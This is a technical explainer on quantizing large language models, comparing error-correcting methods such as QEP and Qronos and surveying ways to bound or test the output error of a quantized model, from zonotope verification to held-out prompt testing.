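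Some of QEP's largest gains at 4 bits came where the baseline method had failed. On Llama-3-8B, QEP cut GPTQ's perplexity from 147.9 to 9.5, but plain round-to-nearest reached 8.5. Where GPTQ already worked well at 4 bits, QEP improved perplexity only slightly and barely changed accuracy. On three multiple-choice tests, it lowered GPTQ's average accuracy by 0.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.3 for Llama-2-13B. At 3 bits, it raised the average for all five models, by between 0.4 and 10 points.

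Zhang and colleagues compared Qronos with GPTQ and with GPTAQ, which Li, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. GPTAQ also rounds weights one after another and accounts for the difference between X and X̃. The table shows WikiText-2 perplexities for Llama 3 models, after a rotation that spreads out large weights. At 2 bits, a further step reduced the largest weights before rounding.

| Model | Original | Bits | GPTQ | GPTAQ | Qronos |
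|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 8.9 | 4 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| | | 3 | 16.1 | 14.7 | 12.9 |
| | | 2 | 24.6 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| 8B | 5.9 | 4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| | | 3 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| | | 2 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.3 |

The calibration text also came from WikiText-2, which favours methods that fit the calibration data closely. Five multiple-choice tests measured accuracy on other material. For the 8B model at 3 bits, average accuracy was 58.8% with GPTQ, 59.3% with GPTAQ and 62.2% with Qronos. At 4 bits it was 72.1%, 72.4% and 71.0%, so Qronos had the lowest accuracy of the three even though it also had the lowest perplexity. A difference of about one point in one model is weak evidence of overfitting, but it shows that slightly lower perplexity on text similar to the calibration data need not mean higher accuracy on other material.

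Quantizing the activations too increased the advantage, since X̃ then differs more from X. With 3 bits for both weights and activations, the 8B model had a perplexity of about 100 with GPTQ, 46.0 with GPTAQ and 20.4 with Qronos. GPTAQ was sometimes unstable, and one of its runs on the 3B model produced no valid number. *Rethinking Residual Errors in Compensation-based LLM Quantization*, the 2026 paper with tests on Qwen3, continues this line of work.

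Zhang and colleagues also measured the accumulated error for the 1B model at 3 bits, as the difference from the original output relative to that output's length. After the last block, the average error over the calibration tokens was 16% lower with Qronos than with GPTQ, so most of it remained. One likely reason is that they restarted the correction at every block by setting X̃ equal to X, so each block compensated only for errors that arose inside it.

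### Why QEP applies only half of the correction

Arai and Ichikawa set the correction strength α to ½ by default and to 0 in the feed-forward layers of Llama-2 70B, although α = 1 would be the natural choice if only error on the calibration inputs mattered. They use values below 1 to limit overfitting, especially when the calibration set is small or unlike the later task, or when a layer has many weights. Their first reason for using α = 0 in large feed-forward layers is to save the computation the correction requires, and they add that omitting it may also improve generalization. They call ½ a representative value and leave tuning to later work.

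Correction relies on earlier layers making similar errors on new text, so it can overfit, as the one-weight example shows. Full correction lowers the weight from 1 to 0.83 because the first calibration token's input was too large. Suppose a new token has an error-free input of 3. The original weight would give the right output, but the fully corrected weight would give an error of 0.52 and the half-corrected weight an error of 0.26. If the input is 1.6 when it should be 2, full correction increases the error from 0.40 to 0.68.

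A regression fitted to a finite sample reduces the error on that sample even when the error has no pattern. Suppose the propagated error is pure noise, unrelated to the inputs, and all 262,144 calibration tokens are independent. With 4,096 features, the regression removes 1.6% of the squared error on the calibration tokens by chance and adds about 1.6% on new ones. With the 28,672 input features of the down matrix in Llama-2 70B, it would remove 11% and add about 12%. These figures come from standard regression formulas for Gaussian inputs. Real tokens from 128 passages are not independent, so the effect could be larger. If they were equivalent to only a tenth as many independent tokens, about 26,000, that would be fewer than the down matrix's input features, and the regression could reproduce any error on them exactly.

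The time needed to build the table X̃ᵀ(X − X̃) also grows with the square of the number of features, so it is about 12 times as long for the down matrix as for a matrix with 8,192 features. According to Arai and Ichikawa, setting α to 0 in selected layers can cut the correction time by about a third to a half. Even so, the total time is moderate. On one older graphics processor, QEP with round-to-nearest took 1.7 hours for Llama-2 70B, compared with 2.9 hours for GPTQ.

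They relate α to a penalty λ‖W − Q‖² on changes to the weights, where α falls from 1 to 0 as λ rises from zero to infinity. With one weight, the two are equivalent. With several features, the penalty reduces the correction most in directions where the calibration inputs are small, while α reduces it equally in every direction. A regression is least reliable in those directions, so a penalty could reduce the unreliable part of the correction and keep more of the rest.

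To test robustness, Arai and Ichikawa quantized Llama-2-7B with three different calibration texts and compared its WikiText-2 perplexity with that of plain round-to-nearest.

| Calibration text | GPTQ | Round-to-nearest with QEP |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| C4 | −0.25 | −0.33 |
| PTB | +0.07 | −0.30 |

GPTQ calibrated on PTB did slightly worse than rounding without any data, but QEP still helped. Arai and Ichikawa credit the control of α for this. The comparison does not isolate the effect of α, because both the rounding method and the correction differ between the two columns. Showing that half the correction is safer than all of it would require a run with α = 1.

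### Fitting blocks or the whole model

A correction within one layer can only adjust that layer's weights. Block-wise methods fit all the weights or grid steps of a block together to keep the block's output close to the original, so they can ignore errors that cancel within the block. For example, if the next matrix uses only the difference between two neurons, an error of 0.3 in both has no effect on the block's output, though both errors would add to a layer-by-layer error measure. Because a block also includes softmax and other nonlinear steps, the fit has no simple least-squares solution. Developers use gradient descent instead, which takes more memory and time.

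Fitting a block involves the same choice of targets as fitting a single layer. A block can compensate for errors from earlier blocks if it receives the quantized model's stream and has to reproduce the original model's output, but not if it receives the original stream.

DiscQuant tries to match the widest target, the model's final distribution over next tokens. Errors that leave the probabilities unchanged, such as adding 1 to every logit, do not affect this match. The target also covers attention, the residual stream and all interactions between layers, none of which the QEP theorem includes.

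A wider target leaves fewer numbers to match for each weight. In Llama-2-7B, with the usual 262,144 calibration tokens:

- A matrix with 4,096 input features has 64 output values to match for every weight.
- A whole block has about 202 million weights and 1.07 billion output values, or about five per weight.
- The whole model has about 6.7 billion weights and 8.4 billion logits, or about 1.2 per weight.

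The count is only a rough guide, because the grid restricts the weights and many of the outputs depend on one another. Methods that fit only the grid steps also have far fewer quantities to adjust. Still, a method that can adjust all of a model's weights on 128 passages could fit those passages in many ways that give different results on other text. With the 8,192 passages that Chee and colleagues used for DiscQuant, the last ratio would rise to about 80.

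GPTQ's result with PTB shows that fitting a narrow sample can hurt performance on other text even when the method fits one layer at a time. But DiscQuant's good benchmark results show that a method can fit the whole model at once without overfitting when the sample is large.

These methods correct errors using the relation between error and input in the calibration text. On a new prompt, the correction reduces the error carried forward from earlier layers only to the extent that the same relation holds. Neither the Qronos formula nor the QEP theorem limits how much the relation can differ on a new prompt, so a model with less accumulated error on its calibration text still has no error bound on other text.

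## The analysis needed to bound the error of a whole model

A proof that a quantized model chooses the same tokens as the original has to follow the rounding errors from individual layers to the logits, for every prompt it claims to cover. Such a proof has four parts:

1. A stated set of prompts.
2. For each block, a limit on the local error that holds for every input these prompts can produce there.
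3. For each block, a limit on how much it can enlarge an error from earlier blocks.
4. A condition on the logits that rules out a change in the output.

The set of prompts largely determines how hard the other parts are. For a list of 1,000 prompts, the developer can run both models and compare the results. But Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can form about 10⁴⁵ ten-token texts, too many to check one by one. Proofs therefore usually cover a continuous set, such as all token vectors whose entries lie within given ranges.

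For the second part, the one-layer error limit holds for every input, but its value depends on how unusual the input is, so the proof needs the largest value over all inputs that can reach the layer. These include inputs in the quantized model, which already contain errors from earlier blocks. The proof has to take the blocks in order, because the error limit after one block determines how large a set of inputs it must consider for the next.

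### The gap between the top two logits

Let z_j be the original logits, z̃_j the quantized model's logits, and a the original model's top token. If no logit changes by more than η, then for every other token j

z̃_a − z̃_j ≥ (z_a − η) − (z_j + η) = (z_a − z_j) − 2η.

Let G be the gap between the top two original logits. Since z_a − z_j is at least G, token a stays on top whenever η < G/2.

Suppose the two highest logits are 7.1 and 6.3, so their gap G is 0.8. If each logit's error is at most 0.39, the first logit is at least 6.71 and the second at most 6.69, so the top token stays the same. With errors of 0.41, the two logits could become 6.69 and 6.71, and the second token would rank first.

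The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change which token ranks first. A sharper condition requires the error in z_j − z_a to be smaller than z_a − z_j for every token j other than the top token a. In the example, the third token could gain up to 5.1 on the first without overtaking it.

A model's confidence gives a lower limit on the gap G between its top two logits. If the top token has probability p, every other token has probability at most 1 − p, so G ≥ ln(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.9, the gap is at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and errors below 1.09 in each logit can't change the top token. When the top two tokens are equally likely, the gap is zero, and no nonzero error limit can guarantee that the top token stays the same.

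If both models always pick the top token, the argument extends to whole answers. Each time the condition holds, both models add the same token, so their inputs at the next step are also the same. For a 500-token answer, the condition must hold at all 500 steps, and the stated set of inputs must include the prompt alone and the prompt followed by each partial answer. If the models instead sample tokens, a logit error of at most η changes each token's probability by a factor of at most e^(2η), or about 1.105 for η = 0.05.

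The condition also requires the local errors to be small. With 32 blocks and a Lipschitz constant of K = 0.1 in each, the depth bound on the error in the stream was 201ε. If the final normalization and output matrix can at most double this error in any one logit, each logit's error is at most 402ε. For a gap of 0.8, the local error ε must then be below 0.001. With K = 0.5, it must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

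If the proven error limit exceeds half the gap, the top token may still stay the same. Soltanalian allows for such cases in his own setting by classifying a low-precision design as feasible, impossible or unresolved. For a quantized language model, a small enough error limit proves that the top token never changes on the stated set, and a single prompt in that set on which it changes disproves this. The question is unresolved if we have neither the limit nor such a prompt.

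### Following a set of inputs through a layer

Set-based verification calculates with sets of inputs instead of single ones. The simplest method replaces each number with an interval that contains all its possible values. A zonotope also includes how the numbers depend on one another. Each number is written as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols e₁, e₂ and so on, which can each take any value from −1 to 1.

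Suppose a neuron has weights (0.6, −0.4), which become (0.5, −0.5) when quantized with a grid step of 0.5. Each input can take any value from 1 to 3. By interval arithmetic, the original output lies between 0.6·1 − 0.4·3 = −0.6 and 0.6·3 − 0.4·1 = 1.4, and the quantized output lies between −1 and 1. Subtracting the quantized interval from the original one puts the error between −1.6 and 2.4.

This range is far too wide, because the subtraction allows the original neuron to receive (3, 1) while the quantized neuron receives (1, 3). The zonotope avoids this by writing the inputs as 2 + e₁ and 2 + e₂ for both neurons:

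- The original output is 0.4 + 0.6e₁ − 0.4e₂.
- The quantized output is 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂.
- The difference is 0.4 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

This is the exact range, a tenth as wide as the one from intervals. Zonotopes are always exact for matrix products with fixed weights, but nonlinear functions require an approximation.

Suppose the neuron now passes its output through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If a number y can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the usual rule replaces ReLU(y) with λy + μ + μe, where e is a new symbol, λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)). For the original neuron, λ = 0.7 and μ = 0.21. For the quantized one, λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25. The difference between the two results is

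0.24 + 0.17e₁ − 0.03e₂ + 0.21e₃ − 0.25e₄,

which lies between −0.42 and 0.90. The new symbols e₃ and e₄ are independent, so the method no longer takes into account that the two neurons have nearly the same output.

| Method | Error before ReLU | Error after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Intervals | −1.6 to 2.4 | −1.0 to 1.4 |
| A zonotope for each network | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.42 to 0.90 |
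| Tracking the difference itself | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |

The last row follows because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart. If the original output exceeds the quantized output by 0.2 to 0.6 before ReLU, the difference is between 0 and 0.6 afterwards.

In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues built a verifier on this idea. It tracks a zonotope for each of two networks and a third for the difference between them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through an example with two identical networks, where the advantage is clearest. The zonotope for the difference stays at exactly zero, whereas separate analyses accumulate errors and produce a nonzero range.

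### Results for small quantized networks

Teuber and colleagues call two networks ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs always differ by less than ε, and top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same class. Checking either property is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. For ε-equivalence, tracking the difference between the two networks sped up verification by a median factor of at least 4.5 in all nine of their comparisons, and by more than 10 in eight.

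For top-1 equivalence, Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between the networks did not help, and they argue that this limitation applies to differential verification in general. A likely reason is that a large set of inputs usually includes some with a small logit gap, where the original network's top two classes are nearly tied and a small difference can swap them. They therefore propose an equivalence property based on the network's confidence, which they could verify over larger parts of the input space.

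*QEBVerif* (2022) presented a tool specifically for bounding quantization error. It first uses intervals to bound the difference between the original and quantized networks, then uses integer programming, an exact but slower method, where those bounds are too loose. The method is complete, meaning it settles every case given enough time, but the paper leaves extending it to other activation functions and architectures as future work.

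*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) also quantizes the activations. Rounding to the nearest integer changes a number by at most ½, so the zonotope gets a new term ½e. The paper handles rounding and clipping together with a single symbol, which halves the number of symbols and gives tighter bounds than handling them one after the other.

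The tests used ten ACAS Xu networks, which recommend manoeuvres to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, with about 13,000 weights in total. The table shows the average width of the error range for one output and the average computing time. A constrained zonotope is a zonotope with added linear inequalities, such as the requirement that a ReLU's output be at least zero.

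| Input range | Zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.012 | 2.3 (1 ms) | 1.4 (94 ms) | 8.5 (422 ms) |
| ±0.051 | 175 (3 ms) | 112 (413 ms) | 74 (611 ms) |
| ±0.102 | 1,108 (3 ms) | 706 (691 ms) | 435 (660 ms) |

The symbolic mode bounds the difference with linear formulas, without the integer programming step. Its bounds were looser on the smallest input range but tighter on the larger ones.

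Widening the input range by a factor of about nine widened the constrained zonotope's error range by a factor of about 500. Most of this extra width probably comes from the analysis, not from quantization. At ±0.074, both zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the step for weights and hidden activations was 16 times smaller at 10 bits. Debbas and colleagues analyze the two networks separately, with different symbols for their inputs. Doing the same in the small example above would make the zonotope bound before ReLU as loose as the interval bound. But sharing the input symbols barely changed their average result, so looseness in the later layers must also matter.

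### Verification of attention

In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so a verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain numbers. Softmax then divides by another uncertain number. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first algorithm for bounding these operations, which encloses each product between two planes.

If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, then (q + 1)(1 − k) can't be negative, so qk ≤ q − k + 1. This linear upper bound is exact when q = −1 or k = 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it gives 3 instead of −1. The mirror-image bound, −q + k + 1, is exact at that point but gives 3 instead of −1 at q = −1 and k = 1. At q = k = 0, both bounds give 1 instead of 0.

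Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two planes and use gradient descent to find the best mixture for each product. They tested classifiers that label sentences as positive or negative, with up to six layers and 512 features. The verifier had to prove that the classification stays the same however one word's vector moves within a given distance. For six-layer models, their method proved this for distances up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could. These models used a simpler normalization that does not divide by the standard deviation.

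Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found the tightest bound for softmax that can be derived from intervals for the scores alone. A tighter bound requires information about how the scores depend on each other or on the values that attention sums. They tested their method on small image classifiers with attention.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proved that finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if the query can vary and each token's entries lie in given intervals. The difficulty comes from the products of queries and keys. When the query is fixed, an efficient exact method exists despite the softmax.

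His own method gives an upper bound and accounts for the dependence between attention weights and values. He tested it on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on five prompts of about 20 tokens. Every token vector entering a head could move by a set fraction of its length. The table shows the median gap between the bound and the largest output found, as a share of the range over which the head's output can move.

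| Allowed movement | Ataei's method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 20.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.8% | 23.3% |
| 1% | 13.5% | 32.2% |
| 2% | 21.2% | 34.9% |

If a head's inputs change by 1%, the bounds allow the most affected attention weight in a typical head to vary by a factor of about 14. Quantization may well change the inputs by more than 1%, since 4-bit rounding can change weights by about 12% on average. The median calculation took 382 seconds on a 13-token prompt, so checking all 144 heads on one such prompt would take about 15 hours. This would cover only one token position and one direction of each head's output, and the results would still have to be combined across heads and blocks to bound the error in the logits.

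Most verifiers bound each operation separately and add up the bounds. Ataei proves that the result can be very loose for second-order terms, using the variance in LayerNorm as an example. Suppose a vector of 768 entries can move by a total distance of ρ. If one entry changes by nearly ρ, the others can hardly change, but separate bounds allow every entry to change by nearly ρ at once and so overestimate the second-order term by a factor of 767.

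All these transformer verifiers compare one model's outputs on different inputs. To compare an original model with a quantized one, they would also have to account for the weight errors in the attention matrices.

### Sensitivity along actual prompts

On a given prompt, a block may enlarge errors much less than its Lipschitz constant allows. The Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input, describes this local behaviour when it is calculated at the vectors the prompt produces. In a model with 32 blocks, an error made in the first block passes through the other 31. If each of these can enlarge errors by a factor of 1.5, the error can grow by a factor of about 288,000. If each enlarges errors by a factor of at most 1.02 on a particular prompt, the error grows by a factor of at most about 1.8, to first order.

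Multiplying the Jacobians themselves also shows whether the directions that different blocks stretch line up, which the product of the Lipschitz factors ignores.

For the top token, the developer doesn't need the whole Jacobian. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the gradient g_ℓ of the logit gap with respect to the stream after every block. If block ℓ introduces a local error e_ℓ, the gap changes by about

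Σ_ℓ g_ℓ·e_ℓ.

This sum accounts for cancellation between blocks, which the depth bound ignores, but it is accurate only for small errors. In the earlier attention example with two keys whose scores differ by 6, the larger weight changes at a rate of about 0.0025 per unit of score difference. If an error reduces the difference by 0.4, this rate gives a change of 0.00099, and the true change is 0.00121. If the error reduces it by 5, the rate gives 0.012, but the true change is 0.27, about 22 times as large.

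A limit on the curvature, the rate at which the Jacobian itself changes, turns the estimate into a bound. For a function F with Jacobian J at x, suppose the curvature is at most C at every point within a distance ρ of x. Then for any error Δ no longer than ρ,

‖F(x + Δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ ‖J‖·‖Δ‖ + ½·C·‖Δ‖².

In the example, the curvature is at most 0.0037 while the score difference stays between 5.6 and 6. For the error of 0.4, the bound is 0.00128, slightly above the true change of 0.00121. For the error of 5, the curvature reaches 0.096 within the range and the bound rises to 1.2, which is useless because the weight can never change by more than 1.

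For a whole model, the proof has to bound the curvature of every block, which again requires set-based methods. Ataei notes that verifiers handling one operation at a time give especially loose bounds, because the term they have to bound contains only second-order and higher parts.

More basically, the covered neighbourhood may not contain any other prompt. Running both models on a single prompt gives the exact logit errors, so a bound is useful only if it also covers other prompts. But changing one word moves a token's vector far. If two token vectors have the same length and are perpendicular, replacing one with the other moves the vector by 141% of its length, whereas Ataei's method is most accurate for movements below about 0.4%. Ataei can find the exact worst case for a fixed list of possible word replacements, but again only for one head.

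### Testing on held-out prompts

A statistical test treats the model as a black box. The developer draws n prompts at random from those the model will receive, runs the original and quantized models on each, and counts failures by a fixed criterion. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 3,000 and p = 0.1%, this is just under 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 prompts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

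The result requires no assumption about the layers and holds for a model of any size. One failure in 3,000 prompts raises the limit to 0.16%, and ten raise it to 0.56%. The developer would need about 3 million prompts without a failure to show by this method that fewer than one prompt in a million fails. A limit of 0.1% would still allow up to 100,000 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million prompts a day.

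Prompts from the same conversation or template are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. The developer must also choose the quantized model before looking at the test results. If the developer instead tests 20 versions on the same 3,000 prompts and picks one that has no failures, each version needs 99.75% confidence to keep 95% confidence over all 20. This raises the limit on the failure rate to 0.2%.

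The criterion for failure should match the harm the developer wants to rule out. Counting every changed token as a failure is usually too strict, because a quantized model that changes 1% of top tokens would fail on nearly every long text. Comparing average accuracy is too lenient, because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. For a mathematics assistant, a failure could be a wrong final answer where the original model was right. For a medical assistant, it could be any change in a recommended dose. If an automatic grader misses a fifth of the failures, finding none in 3,000 prompts limits the true failure rate to about 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

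A test can also bound a continuous quantity, such as the largest logit error on each prompt. If the highest value among 3,000 prompts is 0.3, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.1% of prompts from the same source exceed 0.3. The developer does not have to choose this threshold in advance. If the errors on a new prompt stay within 0.3 and both models read the same text, every top token that leads by more than 0.6 stays the same.

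All these limits depend on where the prompts come from. Suppose Swahili prompts make up 0.5% of the test and 10% of later use, while other prompts become less common. Each Swahili prompt then counts 20 times as much, so the limit on the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2%. A test with no Swahili prompts would give no limit on their failure rate. Testing 3,000 prompts in each language would give each language its own limit of 0.1%.

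No such correction works against someone who looks for failures. If one prompt in a million fails, an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Ruling this out requires a proof that covers every prompt in the stated set.

### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Inputs covered | Main assumptions | Cost | Scale shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running both models | The prompts on the list | Same calculation when deployed | Two runs per prompt | Any model that the developer can run |
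| Lipschitz constants | All inputs for which the constants and local limits hold | Valid limits for every block | Low once the constants are known | Formulas for any depth, but very loose in deep models |
| Zonotopes for quantization error | All inputs in a box | Exact description of both networks | Milliseconds to about a second | About 13,000 weights |
| Transformer verification | Small movements of token vectors | Unchanged weights; simplified normalization in some tests | Up to minutes for one head of GPT-2 small | Classifiers with six layers; single heads of GPT-2 small |
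| Jacobians with curvature bounds | Inputs near a given prompt | Curvature bound for the whole neighbourhood | One backward pass, plus the curvature bounds | Gradients for large models; no useful curvature bound for a whole one |
| Held-out test | All but a small share of prompts from the same source | Independent prompts and a fixed criterion | Thousands of runs of both models | Any model that the developer can run |

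The methods that work for large models cover either listed prompts or a share of prompts from one source. Methods that cover every input in a continuous set have handled only small networks or parts of larger ones. A developer can combine methods, for example by using gradients to find weak layers and a held-out test to check the finished model.

### Giving sensitive layers more bits

Sensitivity estimates can improve a quantized model even when they are too uncertain for a proof. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* gives a formula for the expected increase in loss from quantizing one matrix. For token t, let x_t be the input to the matrix and g_t the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −δ/2 and δ/2, the formula becomes

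expected increase in loss ≈ (δ²/24)·T,

where T is the average of ‖g_t‖²·‖x_t‖² over the calibration tokens. Two earlier methods, HAWQ-V2 and Q-BERT, use a similar measure to choose the number of bits for each layer.

One more bit per weight removes about three quarters of this increase but costs more memory in a larger matrix, so the developer should compare the reduction in loss per extra bit stored. The losses in this example are made up:

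| Matrix | Weights | Estimated loss at 3 bits | Reduction from a fourth bit | Reduction per million extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.8 million | 0.004 | 0.0030 | 0.00018 |
| B | 45.1 million | 0.006 | 0.0045 | 0.00010 |
| C | 16.8 million | 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.00004 |

Matrix A should get the extra bit first, although matrix B causes the larger loss. The formula is only approximate for GPTQ, because GPTQ's errors are not independent, but the developer can measure each matrix's effect directly by quantizing only that matrix.

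A developer who wants a lower worst-case bound may instead give more bits to early blocks. With K = 0.1 in each of 32 blocks, halving the local error lowers the depth bound by 9.6ε in the first block but by only 0.5ε in the last. But if the true amplification is much smaller than the bound calculated from K, this rule wastes bits on early blocks.

The gradient of the logit gap shows which blocks matter for a particular failure. Suppose the original gap is 0.5 and four blocks change it by −0.35, −0.10, −0.15 and +0.05. These add up to −0.55, so the top token changes. If a finer grid halves the first block's contribution, the total becomes −0.375 and the original token stays on top by 0.125. But requantizing a block also changes the direction of its error, so the developer has to run the model again to check.

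Prompts that guided the choice of bits cannot serve as independent test prompts. A developer who repairs failures found among 3,000 test prompts therefore needs 3,000 new prompts to establish a 0.1% limit on the repaired model's failure rate.
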